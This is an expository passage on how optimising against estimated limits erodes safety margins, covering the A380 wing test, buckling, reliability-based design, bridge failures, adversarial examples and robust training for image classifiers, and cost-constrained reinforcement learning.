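Loads above the limit are rare but do occur. Zipay and colleagues cite a Boeing 707 that broke up over Japan in 1966 after turbulence put a gust load on it well above the design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP survived an uncontrolled dive in which the people on board felt up to 5 g, or five times normal gravity.

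### The A380 wing test

On 14 February 2006, engineers in Toulouse bent the wings of an Airbus A380 upward to test whether they could carry the ultimate load. The structure ruptured between the engines at 1.45 times limit load, when the wingtips had risen 24.3 feet (7.4 metres). That was 3.3% short of the target, according to Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that both wings cracked at the same moment.

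Airbus had predicted the strength with a finite element model, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. AIN reported that the model had estimated the point of failure to within 3%, and that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error in the test. The 3% error caused a failure because the predicted strength was so close to the requirement, and it would have gone unnoticed if the wing had been designed with a 10% margin of safety.

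Other airliners have also broken close to 1.5 times limit load. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* reports that in Boeing's tests, the wings of the original 777 snapped at 1.54 in 1995 and the skin of the 777X buckled at 1.48 in 2019. All three structures failed within 4% of the requirement, one above it and two below. The boundary effect predicts this when the estimate is fairly accurate. But three tests are too few to establish a failure rate, and tests that fall short attract more attention than those that pass.

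A large aircraft also has many strength constraints, since it contains tens of thousands of structural parts. Suppose designers trim 1,000 critical parts to a predicted margin of zero, and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the weakest part will then be about 3.2% below the requirement. A shortfall like the A380's can therefore occur even when the typical error is small.

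Airbus did not break a second wing, and Noël Forgeard, then co-chief executive of its parent company EADS, said it would not repeat the test, according to Flight International. Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus had begun fitting an interim strengthening package to aircraft in production. The European Aviation Safety Agency had accepted the company's approach but not yet the modifications. A magazine report reproduced in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results* describes strips added to some of the wing's stringers, the long stiffeners attached to its skin. The strips and their bolts added 30 kg in all to wings that Airbus had already built.

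EASA certified the aircraft in December 2006. According to an unsourced comment in a forum thread started by Hermano Lobo (2007), *The A380 wing*, Airbus satisfied the regulators by using the broken wing to calibrate its model, then showing by calculation that the strengthened wing would reach 1.5 with an allowance for the model's remaining error. FlightGlobal's *Airbus has to prove A380 wing is compliant after early 'rupture'* similarly reported that the company would rely on structural analysis and production improvements.

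American rules allow analysis to replace a test only if experience has shown the method to be reliable on similar structures, a condition that resembles a validity domain. After the test, Airbus had measurements up to 1.45 times the limit load and needed to extrapolate by only 3%. The calculation also had to rule out the failure of any other part between 1.45 and 1.5, because the test could not.

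Airbus had designed the wing so close to the required strength that a small error left it below the requirement. The wing was still very strong, since the error only reduced its reserve above the limit load, the highest load expected in service, from 50% to 45%. If a designer had instead minimized weight against the limit load itself, with no safety factor, the same percentage error could have produced a wing that broke at 0.97 times that load.

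### Why the lightest design may buckle early

The 777X failed by *buckling*, a sudden sideways bending under compression. A plastic ruler pressed at both ends buckles under much less force than it takes to crush the plastic. The buckling load depends on stiffness and shape. A thin-walled structure can buckle in several ways, called *modes*. For example, a panel with stiffeners can bend as a whole, or its skin can wrinkle between the stiffeners.

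Suppose such a panel would bend as a whole at 100 tonnes and its skin would wrinkle at 130. The skin is thicker than necessary, so the designer moves some metal from it to the stiffeners until both modes occur at, say, 112 tonnes. The panel weighs the same and appears to carry 12% more. The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson called a design whose two modes occur at the same load the "naive" optimum. The calculation covers each mode separately and leaves out what happens when they occur together.

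A simple model devised by Giuliano Augusti shows why this matters. A rigid bar stands upright on a hinge, carrying a weight. One spring resists tilting to the north or south, and an equally stiff spring resists tilting to the east or west. If P₀ is the load at which the bar starts to tilt, the load that holds it in balance at an angle θ is

- P₀ × θ/sin θ, if it tilts in one direction only
- P₀ × 2θ√(cos 2θ)/sin 2θ, if it tilts by θ in both directions at once.

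At an angle of 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, the first formula gives 101.5% of P₀ and the second gives 96.5%. A bar that tilts in one direction can therefore support slightly more load as it leans further, while a bar that tilts in both directions supports less and less, so it collapses. If one spring is much stiffer than the other, the bar first tilts only in the weaker direction, where it is stable. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) similarly describes how a structure is stable when the buckling loads of two modes are well separated, but can become highly unstable as those loads approach each other.

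Real columns are never perfectly straight. In a structure that loses support as it deforms, even a small initial tilt lowers the peak load. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter calculated by how much in his 1945 thesis. For small imperfections in structures like Augusti's, the loss of strength is proportional to the two-thirds power of the imperfection, so an imperfection one eighth the size still causes a quarter of the loss. For another class of structures, the power is one half, so an imperfection a quarter the size causes half the loss.

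In a numerical example, Kouhia and colleagues model a square column as a rigid bar on a spring and minimize a cost that rises with the column's cross-section and the strength of its metal. In the naive version, the column's buckling load and crushing load must each be at least as high as the design load. The cheapest column meets both requirements exactly, so the failures that coincide are buckling and crushing rather than two kinds of buckling.

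For a column 20 times as long as it is wide, their equation then reduces to

load ÷ design load = tanh(80(θ − θ₀)) ÷ (80 sin θ),

where θ₀ is the initial tilt and θ is the tilt under load. The function tanh represents a spring that resists less and less as the metal approaches its strength limit. If the column starts out perfectly upright, it carries the full design load. If it starts with a tilt of 0.005 radians, or 5 mm per metre of height, the load peaks at 55% of the design load. With one eighth of that tilt, it still loses 16% of its strength. A column that is only 10 times as long as it is wide, designed in the same way for a correspondingly larger load, keeps 67% of its strength with the larger tilt.

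These figures are still optimistic, because they ignore how compression reduces the column's resistance to bending. With that effect included, the equations of Kouhia and colleagues give 62% of the design load for a perfectly upright column and 44% for one that starts with a tilt of 5 mm per metre.

In this model a tilt can only weaken the column, so every column built to the naive optimum falls short, whereas with symmetric errors only half would. The formula for a perfect column is reasonably accurate when the modes are far apart but inaccurate when they coincide, and minimizing cost or weight leads to designs where they coincide. This happens without noisy estimates, so it is not the selection effect. It is closer to the extrapolation effect, because the search moves to designs for which the formula no longer works.

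*Mode Interaction in Structures* says that the naive optimum may still be the best design, even though imperfections may make it weaker than estimated. In the panel example, imperfections might lower the optimized panel's strength from 112 tonnes to 95, and the original panel's from 100 to 90. The optimized panel would still be stronger for its weight. The danger is that a designer will choose its load on the assumption that it can carry 112 tonnes.

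One remedy is to include the imperfection in the constraint. Kouhia and colleagues required the column to carry the design load with an assumed initial tilt, and minimized both its cost and its sensitivity to imperfections. The resulting designs used the weakest metal allowed and a thicker column. But the designer must first recognize that buckling is possible. *Buckling of Shells* (Bushnell, 1981) notes that engineers unaware of buckling have sometimes left inadequate safety margins. The failures it describes include the 1972 collapse of a 38-metre steel water tower during its first filling.

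### Limiting the probability of failure

The examples so far assign each load and dimension a single value. *Reliability-based design* describes the uncertain quantities with probability distributions instead. Deb, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability-Based Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that the ordinary optimum usually lies on a constraint surface, or where several meet, so variation in the dimensions or materials often makes it infeasible. Their remedy is to replace the constraint g(x) ≤ d with a limit on the probability of breaking it:

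P(g(x) > d) ≤ p,

where p might be one in a thousand or one in a million. The solution then moves inward from the original limit, by a distance that depends on the uncertainty at that point. The ellipsoidal margin for linear programs works in a similar way.

The failure probability is hard to calculate. Random sampling is simple, but if the probability is one in a million, about a million simulations are needed to see one failure, and the optimizer must repeat this for every candidate design. A faster method rescales the uncertain quantities so that each has a standard normal distribution, then finds the combination of values closest to the averages that causes failure. Its distance from the averages is the *reliability index*, β. If the boundary between safety and failure is flat near that point, the failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds β, which is 0.13%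 for β = 3 and 3.4 in a million for β = 4.5. If the boundary curves toward the design, the true probability is higher.

Zipay and colleagues relate the safety factor to the probability of failure with a simple model. It assumes that loads follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and that the structure breaks at exactly the ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a safety factor of 1.5 puts the breaking load at 4.5 standard deviations. They estimate weight with a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. The table combines the model and the formula.

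| Load at which the structure breaks, relative to limit load | Structural weight, relative to the first row | Loads that break the structure, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 3.4 |
| 1.45 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 1.4 | 96% | 13 |
| 1.25 | 90% | 88 |

Reducing the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.25 saves about 10% of the structural weight and makes failure 26 times as likely. On these assumptions, the A380's shortfall would have doubled the probability of failure. Correcting the shortfall added much less than the 2% of structural weight in the table, because Airbus needed to strengthen only one area.

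The limit on failure probability is also an estimated constraint, and minimizing weight pushes the design to that limit. If the standard deviation of the loads is 10% larger than the designer believes, a structure designed for 3.4 failures per million will have about 21 per million. The probability depends on extremely rare loads, for which there are few data. So reliability-based design removes the 50% failure rate at the old limit, but the boundary and selection effects can recur at the new limit.

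Reliability methods put the extra strength where the uncertainty is greatest, whereas a uniform factor of 1.5 gives a well-understood part the same protection as a poorly understood one. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, favour a compromise that keeps fixed factors but sets them through detailed studies of how loads and strengths vary. Muller and Schmid, writing for the US Air Force, expected reliability methods to spread but thought some safety factor would still be needed because it covers many contingencies.

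### Conservative surrogate models

A detailed simulation of a structure can take hours, and an optimizer may need to check thousands of designs. Engineers therefore often simulate a few dozen designs, fit a fast formula called a *surrogate* to the results, and use it to predict the simulation's output for the rest. The surrogate approximates the simulation, which itself approximates the real structure, so the boundary effect applies to the errors in both.

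A *conservative surrogate* is deliberately biased toward safety. Engineers can build one by forcing the fitted formula to predict no more strength than the simulation found at any of the sampled designs, or by fitting the formula normally and subtracting a margin from its predictions. Felipe Viana, Victor Picheny and Raphael Haftka proposed in 2010 that engineers choose this margin by cross-validation. Engineers leave out one simulated design at a time, refit the surrogate to the others, and record its error on the omitted design. A margin that covers 95% of these errors should make about 95% of predictions safe.

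The weight added by the margin depends on the surrogate's accuracy. If the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4%, the 95% margin is 6.6%. By NASA's weight formula, building in that much extra strength adds about 4% to the structural weight. Halving the errors would roughly halve the added weight, so it can be worth running more simulations to get a lighter structure.

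The 95% figure is an average over the sampled designs, and the optimizer does not choose designs at random. The margin can therefore fail at the chosen design, as often happened with the margins Thind and colleagues tested. It is safer to run the full simulation on the chosen design, add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and repeat the search until the surrogate and the simulation agree.

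This procedure corrects errors in the surrogate but not in the simulation. If the simulation assumes perfectly straight columns, even a surrogate that matches it exactly will lead the search to the naive optimum. Finding that kind of error requires physical evidence, such as measurements of real imperfections or a test like the A380's.

### Whether success wears margins away

Some historians of engineering argue that a whole profession presses its designs against a limit over decades, much as calculation can do to a single design in a few months. In a 1977 paper on structural accidents, Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker pointed to a series of bridge disasters: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. The series continued when several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction between 1969 and 1971. If those collapses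 are dated to 1970, the disasters are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. The engineer and writer Henry Petroski later made the pattern widely known.

The proposed explanation is that engineers build the first bridges of a new type cautiously. When these stand, later engineers make the spans longer and the structures lighter. An effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges becomes more important as the proportions change, but nobody calculates it because no earlier design required it. Eventually it causes a bridge to collapse. This is the extrapolation effect over a generation of designs, with engineers extrapolating from experience instead of a fitted model.

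The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest case. Its main span was 853 metres long, but the girders stiffening the deck were only 2.4 metres deep, a ratio of about 1 to 350. The ratio was about 1 to 170 at the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier. An earlier plan had included trusses 7.6 metres deep, but the shallower girders were cheaper. The bridge was strong enough for the steady loads that its design theory dealt with. Four months after opening, it collapsed in a wind of about 68 km/h, well below the steady wind its designers had allowed for. The twisting deck drew energy from the wind, and each twist made the next one larger.

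A larger safety factor on the steady wind load might not have saved the bridge, because it would have required more resistance to sideways force, and the deck lacked resistance to twisting. A margin protects against an unmodelled failure only if that failure depends on the strength that the margin increases. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, in 1854. Engineers had known about the effect but did not include it in the calculations for Tacoma.

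The other cases fit less well. The Tay Bridge had defective ironwork, and its designer had made no explicit allowance for wind. At Quebec, the engineers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. That was an avoidable mistake in a known calculation, although a larger safety margin might have covered the error.

The thirty-year interval rests on four gaps between failures that the proponents selected from a much longer list. The collapses in Minneapolis in 2007 and Genoa in 2018 don't fit it. London's Millennium Bridge, which closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed under pedestrians, is sometimes counted as the next in the series, but it did not collapse. A list of failures also leaves out every type of bridge that became lighter without disaster. To test the claim, historians would need to trace the reserve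 strength of whole families of bridges, including those that survived. The existing cases make the mechanism plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how often shrinking margins lead to failure.

In aerospace, some safety factors have fallen and others have not. The factor of 1.5 for aircraft has not fallen since the 1930s, although better analysis lets designers trim any strength above it, as may have happened with the A380. In spacecraft, Zipay and colleagues trace the now common factor of 1.4 to a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned American spaceplane. That study paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted a second factor of 1.0, which leaves no reserve. To compensate, engineers added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit loads during ascent. Zipay and colleagues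 list several later overloads in human spaceflight, none of which led to the loss of a crew.

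## Adversarial examples inside a perturbation limit

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, δ for the change, and L for the classifier's *loss*, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker's problem is to

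maximize L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The limit ε is exact, because anyone can measure how much a pixel has changed. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The estimate is the classifier, which its developers fitted to a finite set of labelled images. Attackers often change pixels by the full ε, but this causes no boundary effect because the limit is exact. They look for errors deliberately, unlike a haulier or an investor, who selects favourable errors by accident.

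The exact limit stands in for a vaguer requirement, that the picture should look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that if every pixel may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a linear classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s by calculating a score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and answers "7" if the score is positive. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative one. The best change is therefore δᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ), and it raises the score by

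ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm,

where m is the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, which reverses the answer for any "3" with a score between −0.96 and 0.

If the attacker instead added or subtracted ε at random, most of the changes would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 0.017. The deliberate change produces a shift √3,072 (about 55) times as large, so a classifier can pass a test with random noise and still fail when an attacker searches for a change that fools it.

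Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and tested it on a linear classifier of 3s and 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For neural networks, they treated the loss as linear near the image and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered in this way. Training on altered digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size resulted in an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

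Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. The networks it examined are made of many linear pieces, and it found that they switch between pieces more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The calculation of how small changes can add up is exact for linear classifiers but at best an approximation for deep networks.

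### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* makes the attack part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write the problem as

minimize over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximization finds the most damaging allowed change to each image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. This is robust optimization, with the allowed changes as the uncertainty set.

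For a linear classifier, the inner problem has the exact solution derived above. The score must favor the correct answer by at least ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This has the same form as the interval margin for linear programs, except that the errors are in the inputs rather than the coefficients. For a neural network, the trainer has to search for a solution. Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent*, which starts at a random point within the limit. It then repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the limit.

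They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, using seven search steps and ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Under the same limit, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images to see whether a longer search would find much worse changes. The final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that the method comes close to the worst change a gradient-based search can find. They acknowledge that it could still miss isolated peaks in the loss.

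The training can fail if the inner search is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on one-step changes with a large ε, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

### Just outside the trained limit

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at 8/255. Their attack aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so their figures are not comparable with those of Mądry and colleagues.

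| Limit on the change | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | not given | 1.4% |

Accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points per brightness step both between 5 and 8 and between 8 and 16, so the protection does not end abruptly at 8/255. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues did find a sharp drop just beyond the trained limit of 0.3.

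The limit used so far, called ℓ∞, caps the largest change to any single input value. An attacker can also work within an ℓ2 limit, which caps the straight-line length of the whole change and so allows large changes to a few pixels. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested classifiers against twelve kinds of attack, including some that warp the image or shift its colours.

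| Attack used in the test | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 83% |
| ℓ2 | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| ℓ∞ | 8% | 58% | 1% |
| Warping | 5% | 43% | 70% |
| Colour shift | 34% | 68% | 13% |
| All twelve (correct under every one) | 0.5% | 13% | 1% |

Training on ℓ∞ changes helped against ℓ2 changes, but not the reverse. Part of the reason may be that the ℓ∞ limit allows larger changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, changing every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ limit gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Size can't be the whole reason, because a classifier trained on warping kept 78% accuracy against ℓ2 changes and only 1% against ℓ∞ changes. These failures are examples of the extrapolation effect, or extremal Goodhart, because the attacks leave the region that training covered.

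Training on several norms at once widens the region in which a model is robust. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models* (2021) reports that this training almost doubled accuracy against the worst of several unfamiliar attacks, with little loss on unaltered images. But Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

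### Defences that only hindered the search

A successful attack proves that a classifier fails within the limit, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a perturbation that works. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation. A better search can lower it even if the classifier stays the same.

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A defence can hide the gradient without correcting any of the classifier's errors. It might add a step that has no usable gradient, alter the image at random so that the gradient keeps changing, or repeat a calculation until the gradient vanishes or explodes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls all of these *obfuscated gradients*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined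 nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers developed attacks to get around each type.

This would be expected if researchers keep the designs that do best against a weak attack. A classifier can score better because it makes fewer errors or because the attack finds fewer of them, and selecting by score rewards both. Similarly, when a developer checks any constraint only with a weak search, optimizing against that check can produce solutions whose violations it misses.

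To standardize how defences are tested, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published defences and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

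RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their lowest accuracy under any known attack and also lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
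| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first. The result for the method of Mądry and colleagues is still less than two points below the 45.8% they reported in 2017.

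MeanSparse is a component added to a trained classifier to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that approximates the gradient through the added component reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. Apparent gains also became losses for another CIFAR-10 model and for the leading CIFAR-100 model, which went from a two-point gain to a 0.4-point loss. Ranking by AutoAttack alone would put a MeanSparse model first on both RobustBench leaderboards. This is a selection effect, because such a ranking favours defences against which AutoAttack happens to be weak.

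The problem persists despite better tests. Talluri describes how defences that use an image generator to clean the input collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five common checks for gradient obfuscation even when its apparent strength comes from obfuscation.

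Defences that work usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

### Estimation errors or useful features

One explanation for adversarial examples is that the search finds images for which the classifier's output is a poor estimate of the true label. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere in that space. On this view, ordinary images rarely expose the mistakes that the search finds.

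In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation. They argue that images contain what they call *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice and that small changes to the image can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features.

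To test this, they took the CIFAR-10 training images and chose a new label for each at random. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it the new label, then trained a fresh classifier on the altered images with the new labels. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". The new classifier labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. This should not have been possible if the alterations exploited only quirks of the original classifier.

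In a stricter version, every image of one category received the same new label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. A classifier that learned from what was visible in the pictures would then give wrong answers on the test. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned real information about the categories from the alterations. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that features of this kind are common in medical data too.

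Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. They built datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with methods that don't use labels. With one method on CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary images, and networks trained on non-robust features reached 43%. This is good evidence that non-robust features are less broadly useful, but it doesn't refute the claim that those features predict labels, which is what matters for a classifier trained on labels.

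Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and Crawford and colleagues found that some are instead *bugs* specific to the attacked network. They tested each successful attack on four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and counted it as a bug if it had little effect on them. For an ordinary network, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs at a limit of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. For the adversarially trained network, the share was 37% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Bugs therefore make up a larger share of successful attacks when the allowed change is small relative to the network's resistance.

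Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, so agreement among them does not prove that a feature is real. Crawford and colleagues therefore repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations designed not to affect other networks. The new classifiers scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary images, close to chance, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% when the alterations were unrestricted. This supports treating an alteration's effect on other networks as a sign that it carries real information.

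These experiments are evidence against treating every adversarial example as an estimation error. A classifier that uses a non-robust feature may correctly estimate how a pattern and a label go together in ordinary images. The relationship fails because the attacker changes the pattern without changing the object. Training on more ordinary images would not solve this, and could make the classifier rely on the pattern more. The fault is in the training objective, which rewards accuracy on ordinary images but not resistance to such changes. Adversarial training alters that objective, which may partly explain why it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

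### Guarantees that hold up to a radius

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer, and it replaces the search for such a change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses *randomized smoothing*, which can provide certificates for large networks. The method adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

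Suppose the network gives label A to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and p_A is more than half. The attacker now moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r. The move does most damage if a flat boundary separates A from the other labels and the attacker heads straight for it. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations away, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Label A keeps its majority as long as the image stays on the same side, so the *certified radius*, as *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) also gives it, is

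R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, the radius is 0.58. The guarantee covers every change shorter than that, including ones no attack has tried. It concerns only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

The certificate still depends on an estimate. No one can classify every possible noisy copy, so the method calculates a lower bound on p_A from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the practical maximum at about 4σ. In its experiments, raising σ from 0.12 to 3 increased the average radius for correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier got more images wrong.

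The certificate gives no information beyond the radius, where the answer might change immediately or stay the same under a much larger change. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) explains that the bound is tight, so the method can't certify a larger radius. The guarantee is much weaker for other kinds of change. On an image with 3,072 inputs, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Even a slight rotation can move the image outside the ℓ2 radius.

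Proofs give a minimum for a network's true accuracy within the perturbation limit, and attacks give a maximum. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, certified by a different method, RobustBench lists a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. A better attack could therefore lower the second figure by at most 0.4 points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. RobustBench lists no proven minimum for the leading model, which does far better on both unaltered and attacked images.

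## Reinforcement learning under an estimated cost limit

A reinforcement learning agent usually has to estimate both its objective and its constraint. For example, a simulated robot might earn reward for reaching goals on a floor with marked hazards, and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a hazard. Its developers want as much reward as possible with an average cost of at most 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They know the limit exactly, but the total cost of a policy depends on everything the robot does later, so the learning program has to estimate it.

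The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ. The next state depends on the current state and action. The problem is to find the policy that will

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many episodes and γ, often 0.99, gives later steps less weight.

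A neural network called the *cost critic* estimates the total future cost of taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A reward critic does the same for reward. A *Lagrangian method* combines the two estimates, Q̂_r and Q̂_c, using a multiplier λ, the same kind of penalty per unit of violation that Cotter and colleagues used for classifiers. It alternates between two updates:

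1. Change the policy to increase Q̂_r − λQ̂_c.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the policy's estimated cost and α is a step size.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the cost limit, which rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and can fall once the cost is safely below it.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why an error in the cost estimate does more harm than an error in the reward estimate. Reward estimates can be far from the truth and still be useful, as long as they rank the actions correctly. If they are all double the true values, λ can double to compensate and the policy stays the same. The cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the second update compares it with the limit d. If d is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 23,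 λ falls when it should rise. The boundary effect occurs here because the updates settle only when the estimated cost equals the limit, so a critic that is 20% too low leads to a true cost of 31.25.

How much the critic's error matters depends on where the data come from. An *on-policy* method learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced, and it can compare the limit with their measured cost rather than the critic's estimate. It still needs the critic to work out which actions to change. An *off-policy* method also reuses old episodes, so it needs far fewer new ones. However, its critic has to estimate costs for a policy that differs from those that produced the data, which adds an extrapolation effect.

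### Two routes to underestimation

When the weight λ on estimated cost is above zero, the first update moves the policy toward actions with low estimated cost, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is too low on average. This bias grows with λ. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, their rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their cost estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. If the policy chooses the action with the highest reward minus λ times estimated cost, the estimate understates that action's cost by an average of 1.54λ/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.7 for λ = 0.5, 1.1 for λ = 1 and 1.5 for λ = 3.

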